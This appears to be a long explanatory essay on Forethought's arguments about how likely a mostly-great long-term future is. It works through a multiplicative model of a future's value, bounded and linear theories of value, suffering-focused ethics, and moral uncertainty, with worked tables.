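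The baseline holds only one kind of effort at today's level, the effort to do whatever is best, which philosophers call aiming at the good *de dicto*. Forethought explains it with a woman called Alice, who might help the poor simply because she cares about them. She might instead help them because she thinks it is the best thing to do, and would switch if she learned that something else was better. Only this second motive is held fixed. People still want comfort, love and money, governments still compete, and plenty of people still help the poor because they care about them.

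This baseline has advantages over a count. It excludes the clouds of gas because no likely course of events ends with them, and it doesn't depend on how many creeds anyone lists. People who disagree about human motives can also agree on the size of the target. In the analogy of the voyage to an uninhabited island, the baseline measures the size of the island separately from the crew's ability to navigate.

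The baseline leaves out any extra steering people do, which could matter a great deal. Suppose the baseline share is 1%, there is a 30% chance of far more steering effort than today, and a mostly-great future follows in 20% of those cases. The full probability is then 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%, and 6 percentage points of that come from the extra effort. MacAskill's own estimate rose similarly. He once put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it might be, but raised this to between 5% and 10% after working through arguments about steering.

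There are some other difficulties with the baseline:

- "No more than today" could mean the same proportion of people or the same total effort. If the population grows a thousandfold, these differ by a factor of a thousand.
- The restriction applies only to people who aim at the best outcome. Fanatics and sadists can try as hard as they like, so the baseline isn't a world that nobody steers.
- A world in which concern for the good never grows may also be unusual in other ways, for instance because a dictator suppresses it. The baseline would then be a poor guide to what our own world would be like with the extra effort taken away.
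- Someone still has to supply the probabilities. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask for a "reasonable" distribution, and reasonable people could easily differ tenfold.

### Stating an estimate

Anyone who gives a share should state which futures it covers, how they are counted or weighted, and what the share is conditional on. "Only 1% of possible futures are good" omits all three. A usable version would be "Among futures in which intelligent life from Earth or a successor survives, weighted by my credences, and supposing no more effort towards the best outcome than today, 1% are mostly-great." With the numbers above, the same person would give almost 7% after dropping the condition about effort, even though their beliefs hadn't changed.

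## Modelling a future's value as a product of many factors

A simple model could supply the probabilities that a credence-weighted estimate needs. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as its size and how well its inhabitants live. If they are right, a future that does very badly on one factor loses most of its value, however well it does on the others.

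### Flaws that abundance would not fix

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* lists ways in which a future could lose most of its possible value even if it is rich and free and everyone gets most of what they want for themselves. It covers four issues in the most detail, and a society can go wrong in opposite directions on each.

| Issue | One possible error | The opposite error |
|---|---|---|
| Population | A small population of excellent lives, if what counts is total wellbeing | Vast numbers of brief or barely good lives, if only wellbeing above some threshold counts |
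| Digital beings | People own them like software, and they live much worse than they could | They get full voting rights, soon outnumber humans and run society, if distinctively human values matter |
| Wellbeing | "Happiness machines" feel bliss without autonomy or growth, if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves | People lead rich lives of striving and achievement, if only pleasant experience matters |
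| Space | Whoever arrives first keeps everything, and a few owners control almost all resources | Everyone gets an equal share with little chance to trade, and many shares go to people who waste them |

Playing safe doesn't solve the problem. Leaving most of space as a permanent nature reserve might be the only good outcome on some environmentalist or suffering-focused views, but it loses nearly all the value the future could have on a view that values flourishing lives wherever they are.

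The other possible mistakes on the list are more varied. A society might ban its most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. It might fill the galaxy with copies of one excellent life when variety matters, or tolerate suffering out of respect for autonomy when suffering should count for far more. Some mistakes are esoteric, such as failing to make deals with whoever is running our simulation, if we live in one. The first generation able to fix its values permanently might do so before thinking hard about them. A society could also become so afraid of moral error that it suppresses the freedom it needs to make progress.

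Impatience could also greatly reduce a future's value. A planner in 2100 who discounts value by 2% a year would improve the next year by some amount even if this made every year from 2300 onwards worse by half that amount. If civilisation lasts a million years, the total loss is about half a million times the gain.

The people living in such a future might not notice anything wrong. They wouldn't miss people who were never born, and a society that can redesign its preferences can make itself content with very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that a near-best world feels closer than it is, because people tend to expect one more improvement to make life almost perfect, then raise their standards when they get it. This gives us reason to distrust optimistic intuitions, but history is better evidence of how common the flaws will be.

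### The product model

On some views, a future's value is clearly a product of factors. If total happiness is what matters, a civilisation of beings who feel nothing has no value, however large it is. Moorhouse and MacAskill think less demanding views may have the same structure. A world of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity, and so could a world of happy, diverse drones because they lack freedom.

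In the toy model, each future gets N scores, and its value is their product. The scores are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In one example, the scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

With N factors, the mean value of a future is 2^−N, because each score averages one half and the mean of a product of independent numbers is the product of their means. With five factors, the mean is 1/32, or about 0.031. Moorhouse and MacAskill correctly report that a future at the 75th percentile is worth about 0.034 and one at the 99.9th percentile about 0.48. Nearly three quarters of futures are therefore worth less than the mean, because a few very good futures raise it.

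The share of futures above any value t follows from taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If you take the natural logarithm of a random number between 0 and 1 and drop the minus sign, the result behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens once a minute on average. Multiplying N scores is then like waiting for N events in a row. The product is greater than t exactly when at least N events happen within L minutes, where L = −ln t. The probability of exactly k events in that time is e^(−L) × L^k / k!, and e^(−L) is just t. Adding the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 1 events, and subtracting the total from 1, gives

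share above t = 1 − t × [1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(N−1)/(N−1)!].

Dettmann and Georgiou (2009) mention an equivalent result, that the total waiting time follows a gamma distribution.

To use the formula, we need a value for the best feasible future. This is usually the 99.99th percentile, but the toy example uses the 99.9th. With five factors, the 99.99th percentile is 0.641, so a mostly-great future has to score above 0.321. For that threshold, L is 1.138, the terms in the brackets add up to 3.100, and the share is about 0.6%. The 99.9th percentile would give 1.6%. The choice of percentile matters because the two shares fall on opposite sides of the 1% line for a narrow target.

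| Factors | Mean score | Best feasible score | Mostly-great | Mediocre | Near-worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 16% | 83% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 4.4% | 93% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 0.6% | 85% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.08% | 43% | 57% |

The first few factors mostly turn great futures into mediocre ones. After that, hardly any great futures are left, and further factors push mediocre futures into the near-worthless band. Going from five factors to ten lowers the mostly-great share by only about half a percentage point but quadruples the near-worthless share. The median future's value falls from 1.5% of the best feasible value to 0.06%.

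The last row would look much worse if the standard, the score of the best feasible future, didn't fall as factors are added. With ten factors, that score is only 0.11. Against a perfect score of 1, the mostly-great share would be 0.075% with five factors and about four in a billion with ten.

The standard perhaps shouldn't fall this far. Moorhouse and MacAskill take their percentile over all futures, including those in which people make great efforts to bring about the best outcome, but the model describes futures without those efforts. If such efforts sometimes get every factor nearly right, the best feasible future should score close to 1. The five-factor share would then be closer to 0.075% than to 0.6%.

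### Changing the assumptions

Each row below changes one assumption of the five-factor model and recalculates the best feasible future.

| Version of the model | Mean score | Mostly-great | Mediocre | Near-worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.031 | 0.6% | 85% | 14% |
| No factor can fall below 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.9% | 98% | 0.6% |
| No factor can fall below 0.5 | 0.24 | 7.7% | 92% | 0% |
| Value equals the lowest score | 0.17 | 6.5% | 93% | 0.4% |
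| All five scores are always identical | 0.17 | 13% | 62% | 25% |
| Scores cluster near 1, averaging 0.8 | 0.33 | 22% | 78% | almost 0% |
| Value is the average of the scores | 0.5 | 62% | 38% | almost 0% |

Replacing the product with an average has the largest effect by far, raising the mostly-great share about a hundredfold. In an average, excellent scores make up for a terrible one. A future with four perfect scores and a zero is worth 0.8, compared with 0 in the original model. So whether the factors multiply matters more than the exact shape of each factor.

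If every factor has a low floor, such as 0.1, near-worthless futures almost disappear, but mostly-great ones hardly become more common. A product can't exceed 0.3 unless every factor does, so the floor only removes futures that would have missed the mostly-great threshold anyway. Someone who thinks no single mistake could destroy more than 90% of a future's value should therefore expect a mediocre future, and can still think a great one very unlikely.

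In the clustered version, each score is the highest of four random numbers between 0 and 1. This raises the share of mostly-great futures from 0.6% to 22%, though the factors still multiply. Nothing in the argument so far shows that a moral mistake is as likely to remove 90% of a factor's value as 10%. Spreading the scores evenly relies on the principle of indifference, which has well-known problems, so the 0.6% shouldn't be read as a measurement.

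The row for the lowest score separates the idea that one flaw might spoil a future from the idea that flaws might also compound, so that two moderate ones do more damage than either would alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people for whom everything is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be closer to that of a median life than to that of the best lives. This example supports the first idea, but it fits a rule that values a life by its worst aspect about as well as it fits a product. Under that rule, the mostly-great share is ten times larger than under a product.

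Their other analogy is wealth, which roughly follows the skewed distribution produced by multiplying many factors. People who do well on every factor that builds wealth, including luck, can become hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most of them. This is better evidence of compounding, but it concerns how people acquire something useful, and the factors that make a civilisation good may combine differently.

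### Whether the factors really multiply

Under a view that adds up wellbeing, some of the candidate factors multiply almost by definition. Total value equals the resources used, times the number of beings per unit of resources, times their average wellbeing. Errors about the use of space reduce the first number, and errors about population size or the nature of wellbeing reduce the other two.

The treatment of digital beings is harder to model as a factor because their wellbeing is added to that of humans. If they account for half of all wellbeing in the best feasible future, making their lives worthless removes half the value, and failing them alone can remove more only if their lives become worse than worthless. If they account for 99.9%, the same failure removes nearly all the value, and the sum behaves much like a product. Forethought expects digital beings to vastly outnumber biological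 ones if there are many of them, so a product is a reasonable approximation here.

If groups divide space between them, the future's value is the sum of the values of their territories. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that some groups might use their resources in the best possible way while others don't, which would give the future an intermediate value. If one group controls a third of the resources and uses them perfectly, and the others produce nothing good or bad, the future is worth about a third of what it could be. The product model would apply to each territory separately. Averaging over many territories makes near-worthless futures rarer, but it also makes it hard for the whole to be close to perfect.

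Goods such as freedom and variety are harder to classify. In a product, a low score on one factor makes improving any other less valuable. If one score stays at 0.03, raising another from 0.5 to 1 can't add more than 0.015. If ending poverty matters just as much in a world that mistreats its digital minds, a product is the wrong model for those two issues.

The factors are also unlikely to be independent, since the same institutions may decide many of them. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population too, and a careless dictator could get both wrong. MacAskill considers the extreme case in which all five scores are identical. The mean value of the future then rises from 1/32 to 1/6, even though the average score on each factor is unchanged. He notes the uncomfortable implication that one decision-maker might be better than many, even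 one who does somewhat worse on each issue, because getting everything right together is so valuable. He finds the argument intriguing but urges caution because centralised power has a terrible record. Perfect correlation also raises the near-worthless share from 14% to 25% (see the table), which is another reason for caution.

No one knows how correlated the factors are. MacAskill's list of open research questions includes how likely a society is to get many things right but some crucial things wrong. Some factors may even be negatively correlated, for example if the groups most eager to seize space care least about what they do with it.

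Setting N by counting the items on Forethought's list would also be a mistake, because splitting an issue into parts doesn't make the future any worse. The issue of digital beings, for example, could be split into ownership, death and voting rights. If the parts enter the product as separate factors, each should have scores closer to 1 than the original factor did. Twenty mild factors, with scores clustered near 1 as in the table, lower the logarithm of a future's value by as much on average as five of the original ones. The estimate should depend on the total damage that the flaws are likely to do, and a longer list is only weak evidence that the total is larger.

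### Allowing for futures worse than extinction

Multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a negative number, so the model rules out net-negative futures. Adding more factors doesn't change this. Dettmann and Georgiou note that the logarithm of such a product approaches a normal distribution as the number of factors grows, so the product becomes roughly log-normal and is still always positive. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects an ordinary log-normal distribution for the value produced per unit of resources because people can use resources to create suffering, which can make that value negative.

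The simplest fix is to let one factor be negative. For example, a future's value could be its scale times its quality, where scale runs from 0 to 1 and quality runs from some negative number up to 1. A future with a quality of −0.2 is then worth −0.02 at a scale of 0.1 and −0.18 at a scale of 0.9. Growth therefore makes a future better if its quality is positive and worse if it is negative. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* uses a similar structure, adding up the value of the world at each moment until extinction and letting the total be positive or negative. If the value at each moment is negative, surviving longer makes the total worse.

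*Beyond Existential Risk* supports this treatment of scale with a thought experiment in which the solar system is on course to become a hell full of beings in excruciating pain. Someone could build a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the hell begins or make the hell ten times larger. The essay calls it fairly plausible that the larger hell would be ten times as bad. If so, the person should build it only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%.

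Only one factor should be able to go negative. If two could, a future that was terrible in both respects would count as good, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Population and duration can be separate factors, because more of either makes a terrible future worse. It would be odd if more freedom or fairness also made it worse, so these belong inside the quality factor.

The repaired model still can't show how common terrible futures are. If quality is equally likely to take any value between −0.25 and 1, a fifth of surviving futures are worse than extinction only because the range starts at −0.25. The lower limit could also be far below −1 if the worst feasible worlds are much worse than the best ones are good. Both the range and the probabilities within it have to come from evidence outside the model.

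## Testing how the estimate changes with the moral view

With five factors, the product model gives a mostly-great share of about 0.6%, but only on a moral view that treats a future's value as the product of those factors. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view "fussy" if few likely futures are mostly-great by its standards, and "easygoing" if many are. The dividing line is 1%, the same threshold that defines a narrow target.

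The effect of the moral view is easiest to see when the set of futures is fixed, so here are 100 invented futures, all with survival. One unit of goods is the amount in common-sense utopia. One unit of bads is the amount of suffering that would cancel out one unit of goods, for anyone who thinks happiness and suffering can cancel.

| Future | Tickets | Goods | Bads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia around one star | 20 | 1 | 0 |
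| One happy galaxy | 10 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 0 |
| Ordinary happiness around every reachable star, with rare suffering | 40 | 10²² | 10¹⁵ |
| The best possible use of every reachable star | 1 | 10²⁴ | 0 |
| Every reachable star settled, with more suffering than happiness | 9 | 10²² | 2 × 10²² |
| Machines that feel nothing | 20 | 0 | 0 |

### When value grows in step with resources

On a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value, with no upper limit. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would produce about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Only one ticket in the table is mostly-great on this view, so 99% of the surviving futures lack flourishing.

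The 40 tickets with ordinary happiness everywhere are worth only 0.01 each, because the table assumes that the best use of a star is a hundred times better than using it for ordinary happiness. If ordinary happiness achieved 60% of the best, those tickets would count as mostly-great and the mostly-great share would rise from 1% to 41%. On linear views, a future that uses only a small part of space falls far short of the best, however large the gap between ordinary happiness and the best use. But the size of that gap determines whether settling all of space is nearly enough for a mostly-great future.

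MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a large gap. On a linear view, each region contributes to the total independently of the others, so the best future finds the arrangement of matter that yields the most value per unit of resources and repeats it as often as possible. They think value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed across the likely uses, meaning that a few are far better than nearly all the rest. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations are distributed this way, and experiences may be too. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. In a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Nonhuman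 minds might be capable of far more intense experiences than these.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. Wealth and citations come from social processes that have little to do with how good an experience can be, the survey asked about intensity rather than value, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect Russell and Dostoevsky of hyperbole. A fat tail among possible uses also matters less if people search for the best ones. Someone designing minds for their own pleasure would look for the best designs even if they had no interest in the overall good. They would miss the most valuable designs mainly if pleasure were the wrong thing to look for, or if the best designs for other purposes were very different.

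Uncertainty about whether the tail is fat is enough to make the expected distribution fat-tailed, as the essay says, but it doesn't make the target narrow. Suppose ordinary happiness has a 50% chance of achieving 90% of the best and a 50% chance of achieving 1%. A civilisation of ordinary happiness everywhere then has a 50% chance of being mostly-great, because the top of the scale depends on what a much better informed observer would know.

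MacAskill and Moorhouse also raise a stranger objection to their own argument. A utilitarian might care most about the chance of creating infinite value, or about trading with distant civilisations or whoever is simulating us. People would make the most promising attempts first, so extra resources would add less and less value. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people in such a future would still have to aim at something very specific and unusual, so the target stays narrow.

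### A limit on the value of the whole universe

On linear views, a 0.001% chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Philosophers call this uncomfortable implication fanaticism. Moorhouse is sympathetic to the worry in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*.

A bounded view avoids fanaticism by putting an upper limit on value. As the world gets better, further improvements count for less, and value approaches the limit without reaching it. Whether such a view is easygoing depends on what the limit applies to.

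If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, all of humanity's achievements would be a small addition to the total, because the observable universe is probably a tiny part of everything there is and there are probably vast numbers of beings elsewhere. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so although the view is bounded, value rises almost linearly with what we add. For example, if the universe already contains a million times as much good as we could ever add, and that amount puts it halfway to the limit, then filling half the reachable stars achieves about 50.00001% of the value of filling them all. The mostly-great share in the table therefore goes back to 1%.

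In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove a related result for theories that don't simply add up the value of each life. Average utilitarianism, for instance, ranks populations by their average wellbeing. In their example, ten billion people have wellbeing 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with wellbeing 1.5. Raising everyone gives an average of 2, which no number of new people can match.

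If there are also 10²⁰ beings with wellbeing 0 whom the choice doesn't affect, the total number of beings is nearly the same either way. Raising everyone adds ten billion units of wellbeing and creating n people adds 1.5n, so creating people becomes better once n reaches about seven billion. In general, adding m people with average wellbeing w to N beings with average z changes the overall average by m(w − z)/(N + m). If N is much larger than m, this is almost proportional to m(w − z), so average utilitarianism ranks outcomes as if each new life counted by how far its wellbeing exceeds z. Tarsney and Thomas show that various egalitarian theories also become additive in a large enough world, with extra weight for the badly off.

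How large the background population must be depends on the populations being compared. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population, which includes past animals, is at least substantially larger than the present human population. That may be enough for many choices today. But they also cite Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread among the stars could support at least 10³² century-long lives. Only a far larger population elsewhere would make an average view linear at that scale. The wellbeing of that population would matter too. If aliens live better than our descendants will, then on an average view, adding many happy descendants makes things worse because it lowers the average.

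### A limit on what humanity adds

The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes, however much good exists elsewhere. If common-sense utopia gets most of the way to the limit, the view may be easygoing. For example, a simple curve gives x units of goods a value of x/(x + 0.25), so common-sense utopia (x = 1) is worth 0.8 and the best feasible future is worth almost exactly 1.

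Much then depends on how the view combines goods with bads. It could apply the curve to each of them separately and subtract the results, or it could subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the curve once. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a world of 10 units of goods and 1 of bads with a world of 5 units of goods and no bads. With the curve above, and bads treated as the mirror image of goods, the values are:

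| World | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 goods, 1 bad | 0.976 − 0.8 = 0.176 | value of 9 goods = 0.973 |
| 5 goods, no bads | 0.952 | 0.952 |

On separate aggregation, the single unit of bads greatly lowers the value of the larger world. The first unit of goods adds most of the value from goods, and the other nine add too little to offset the unit of bads.

The same holds on a cosmic scale. Suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² reachable stars and one part in 10²² of what it creates is bad. The same fraction of the world's wealth today, about $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent. The bads still add up to one star system's worth. If one star system of goods gets at least halfway to the upper limit, one star system of bads gets at least halfway to the lower limit, so the future is not mostly-great.

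Under separate aggregation, 31 of the 100 tickets in the table are mostly-great: those for common-sense utopia, the happy galaxy and the best use of everything. The 40 tickets with rare suffering are worth about zero, although they contain ten million times as much good as bad. The nine tickets with more suffering than happiness are also worth about zero, because in both groups the goods and bads are close to their limits. This result is hard to believe, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think any meaningful lower limit is implausible. But without a lower limit, the 40 tickets become far worse than extinction.

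They assume an upper limit low enough that common-sense utopia counts as mostly-great. Raising the limit changes the result. The next table uses the same kind of curve, with separate aggregation and equal upper and lower limits, but varies the share of the best feasible amount of goods needed to get halfway to the upper limit.

| Goods needed to get halfway to the limit | Least goods in a mostly-great future with no bads | Most bads in a mostly-great future if all the rest is good |
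|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 10²² | 1 part in 10²² | 1 part in 10²² |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100% | 33% | 23% |
| No limit | 50% | 25% |

A low limit makes scale matter little and bads matter enormously, and having no limit does the reverse. On the view in the second row, a future can waste 99% of what was possible, or fill 1% of its resources with suffering, and still be about half as good as the best. Of the 100 tickets, 41 are mostly-great on that view, though 40 of them only just pass. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that higher limits make a view closer to linear and give up the intuition about common-sense utopia that made limits attractive. They are right about the intuition, since common-sense utopia would be worth about 10⁻²² in the second row. But that view is still far from linear and still avoids fanaticism, so it seems a more serious candidate than they allow.

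Joint aggregation is much less strict. Under it, 71 of the 100 tickets are mostly-great, including the 40 with rare suffering. But it has a problem that MacAskill and Moorhouse call scale-tipping. Suppose a future contains a million galaxies of goods, a million galaxies of bads that exactly cancel them, and one common-sense utopia around one more star. Its net good is one unit, so it is worth 0.8. Without that star it would be worth 0, and with one star of suffering in its place, −0.8. A change to one star in about 10¹⁸ shouldn't make that much difference.

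A further problem with every limit on humanity's own contribution is that it can favour an option that is worse for the universe. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain 0 or 100 units of good. One option adds 10 units either way, so the universe ends up with 10 or 110. Another adds 110 units if the rest of the universe is empty and removes 89 if it isn't, so the universe ends up with 110 or 11. The second option is better for the universe, because both options have the same chance of producing 110 units, and its other outcome is 11 rather than 10. Yet with a low limit on humanity's contribution, the sure gain of 10 is worth about 0.98, while the gain of 110 and the loss of 89 average out to almost nothing, so the view favours the first option.

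### The best case for an easygoing view

Someone with an easygoing view of value can start from the intuition that a guaranteed common-sense utopia beats a small chance of something even better, and may be more confident in it than in any theory of value. MacAskill and Moorhouse share the intuition but conclude that it is mistaken, because the theories that fit it have worse implications elsewhere.

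In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an EA Forum summary of their essay, a reader proposes a theory that avoids scale-tipping. It multiplies average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off as the population grows, while letting bad worlds get worse without limit. Adding one more happy star to countless others barely changes either factor, so it can't determine which future is better. MacAskill replies that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a similar view, and he agrees that it solves the problem. But he objects that the theory still has to apply only to humanity's contribution, that it makes the value of new lives depend on unaffected ones, and that it probably makes near-term extinction look very good, because the worst futures are so much worse than the best ones are good. The reader concedes these weaknesses and leans towards the total view anyway.

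The proposal may not be easygoing either, because a limit on numbers doesn't remove a fat tail in the quality of lives. In the table of 100 tickets, the best use of a star is a hundred times better than ordinary happiness. If that is because it supports a hundred times as many equally happy beings, 71 tickets can count as mostly-great. But if each being is a hundred times happier, common-sense utopia is worth at most 0.01, and only one ticket counts.

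The total view, like easygoing views, has bad implications. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), written by MacAskill from joint work with Christian Tarsney, lists several. On the total view, a billion galaxies of bliss would be worse than a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering together with enough lives barely worth living. The best future would also probably consist of endless copies of whichever life produces the most wellbeing for the resources it uses.

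In the essay's alternative view, variety adds value. All possible types of experience form a landscape, and each good experience lights up the area around it. Each area has a maximum brightness, so near-copies of an experience eventually add very little. In a toy version with nine regions, a world of identical lives can't reach a value of 6, while a varied world can approach 9. In the full theory, a single type of experience lights up only a tiny part of the landscape, and approaching the maximum might take trillions of trillions of different forms of life.

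This view is bounded and avoids fanaticism, but it is not easygoing. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill concludes that eutopia would be a very narrow target. A future full of joyful and very different human lives could still miss most of what was possible if it had no lives like those of aliens or AIs. A limit on the value of the whole universe usually leads to near-linearity, but this view avoids that because distant beings reduce the value of our lives only if their experiences are similar. In an infinite universe, though, other civilisations may already have had every kind of experience we could create.

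Forethought regards negative value as the strongest argument against the theory. If suffering saturates as happiness does, adding more of it to an already terrible world makes that world hardly any worse, so a barely happy life could justify adding a vast amount of similar suffering. If suffering doesn't saturate, the theory becomes fanatical about suffering, and even a tiny chance of enough suffering outweighs any paradise.

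### When a good future is one without suffering

Some people think that removing suffering is most or all of what makes a future good. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, argue that adding severe suffering to an outcome makes it bad overall, whatever else it contains. Their main reason is that the victim may find the suffering unbearable and deny that anything could make up for it, while nobody is in a comparable position when a happy being never comes into existence. They also find it plausible that nothing is good for its own sake. On this view, a life can at best be free of flaws, and empty space is also free of flaws.

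*Minimalist axiologies and positive lives* (Ajantaival, 2021) calls theories of this kind minimalist because they rank outcomes only by the amount of something bad in them, such as suffering or frustrated preferences. On these views, if all else is equal, all populations whose members have no problems are about equally perfect, whatever their size. No number of lives barely worth living can compensate for lives of torment, so minimalists reject the total view's assumption that bliss can offset suffering.

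Minimalist views don't fit the usual scale, which sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. On these views, painless extinction is as good as a flawless civilisation if nobody else is affected, so the two can't have different values, and "half the best feasible value" has no meaning. An alternative is to count the futures that contain no suffering. The table has 51 of these, but 20 of them are the futures with machines that feel nothing, which a minimalist would rank equal to common-sense utopia.

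Ajantaival's main reply to the charge that no life could be worth living is that lives have positive value through what they do for others, which thought experiments about isolated lives leave out. This suggests a way to restore the scale, because the same could hold for a civilisation. If it can prevent suffering among wild animals or aliens that would otherwise happen, its survival is better than extinction, and the best feasible future is the one that prevents the most suffering. A flawless utopia that helped nobody else would then be worth about zero. This kind of minimalist is very fussy about what a civilisation does for outsiders, rather than about how many stars it fills.

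Many suffering-focused views are less strict. Knutsson and Vinding include views on which happiness counts but suffering generally counts for more. With linear adding, the 40 tickets with rare suffering stay better than extinction unless suffering gets at least ten million times the weight of happiness. The EA Forum's page on *Negative utilitarianism* describes an intermediate view, on which happiness can outweigh only up to some amount of suffering. Whether those 40 tickets are good overall then depends on whether that threshold is above or below 10¹⁵ units. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, the philosopher Clark Wolf thinks happiness and suffering both matter but don't cancel in the usual way, so a future with plenty of both may have no single value.

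### Uncertainty between theories

Nobody knows which of these theories is right, and anyone who gives credence to several has to combine them. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difficulty by comparing two options under three theories, each given a credence of one third. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of a best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future. The last two columns give each option's expected value.

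| Theory | Best | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst | Safety | Upside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits above and below | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Limit above only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

The last two columns use different scales, so their numbers can't be averaged directly. Each theory fixes how the differences in value between outcomes compare with one another, but not how large they are relative to another theory's differences. Averaging the columns first requires deciding which difference is the same size in every theory.

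| Gap that is equal in every theory | Safety | Upside |
|---|---|---|
| From extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| From the worst future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| From the worst future to the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Different gaps for different pairs of theories | 167 | 1,667 |

Numbers are comparable only within a row. The safety-focused option is far better in the first row, and the upside-focused option is better in the others. In the last row, suffering is equally bad on the theory with no limits and the theory with only an upper limit, since both add it up in the same way. The best future is equally good on the two theories with an upper limit. Together, these make the best future worth 10,000 times as much on the theory with no limits as on either of the others.

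MacAskill writes that setting extinction and the best future equal across theories "would be a big mistake", and that it seems natural only because of the notation. His essay with Moorhouse gives a good argument against all three rows that fix a single gap. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using one of these scales would have had to cut the unlimited theory's weight to less than a billionth of its previous value, just when that theory implied that far more was at stake.

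They find it more plausible to give every theory the same spread of values over some fixed distribution of outcomes. Under their assumptions, this makes the two options almost equally attractive, with safety slightly ahead. But the result depends on the distribution. If it makes the best future, common-sense utopia, extinction and the worst future equally likely, the upside-focused option wins by 0.46 to 0.35.

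MacAskill and Moorhouse tentatively conclude that the theory with no limit on value should count for most in choices between futures better than extinction. Their reason is that, on the methods they find most plausible, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger for this theory than for the others. If so, moral uncertainty itself tends to make people fussy. They mention the possible objection that a believer in unlimited value should want most influence in worlds where far more value is possible than in ours, and should therefore have little say here.

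The same choice affects the share of mostly-great futures. Suppose someone splits their credence equally among the linear view, the low limit with separate aggregation and the low limit with joint aggregation. On the combined scale, 31 of the 100 tickets are mostly-great if the gap from extinction to the best future is the same on all three views, but only one is if that gap is 10,000 times larger on the linear view. Averaging the three separate shares gives about 34%, which is the probability that a ticket drawn at random is mostly-great according to whichever of the three views is correct.

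## Adjusting for whether anyone steers towards a good future

The product model's 0.6% leaves out any extra effort to bring about the best outcome, so the true probability could be much higher. We can estimate it by grouping the surviving futures by who steers and how well, estimating the chance of a mostly-great future in each group, and averaging these chances, weighted by each group's probability.

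In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what happens if most people with power come to aim at the good, if only some do but can trade with the rest, and if nobody does. In each case, something might also prevent people from steering the future.

### Would most people come to agree?

Broad convergence can produce a great future only if most people with power reach the right view of what makes a future good and care enough to act on it. If this happened reliably, it would hardly matter who was in charge. A surprising number of people who read early drafts of the essay thought that even a global dictator would probably work out what was best and do it.

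One reason for optimism is that people already agree on a lot. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and autonomy, and many moral disputes are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so people can agree on them without agreeing on what is good in itself. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support a new hospital. But with far more advanced technology, the first might want minds in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, which the second might consider nearly worthless. Some present agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after a long campaign by the US government, and most Mormons now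 disapprove of it.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could still move much further apart. Two walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions are close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. This comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together, which is the point in dispute. If some moral arguments are better than others, more reflection could bring people closer.

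Past moral progress is another reason for optimism. Over the last few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy, and even most dictatorships now pretend to be democratic. If growing wisdom caused these changes, they may continue. But liberal values might instead have spread because of who industrialised first and who won the Second World War, or because they help modern economies grow, an advantage that could disappear once machines do all the work. We would also probably have approved of whichever values spread, because the same history would have shaped ours.

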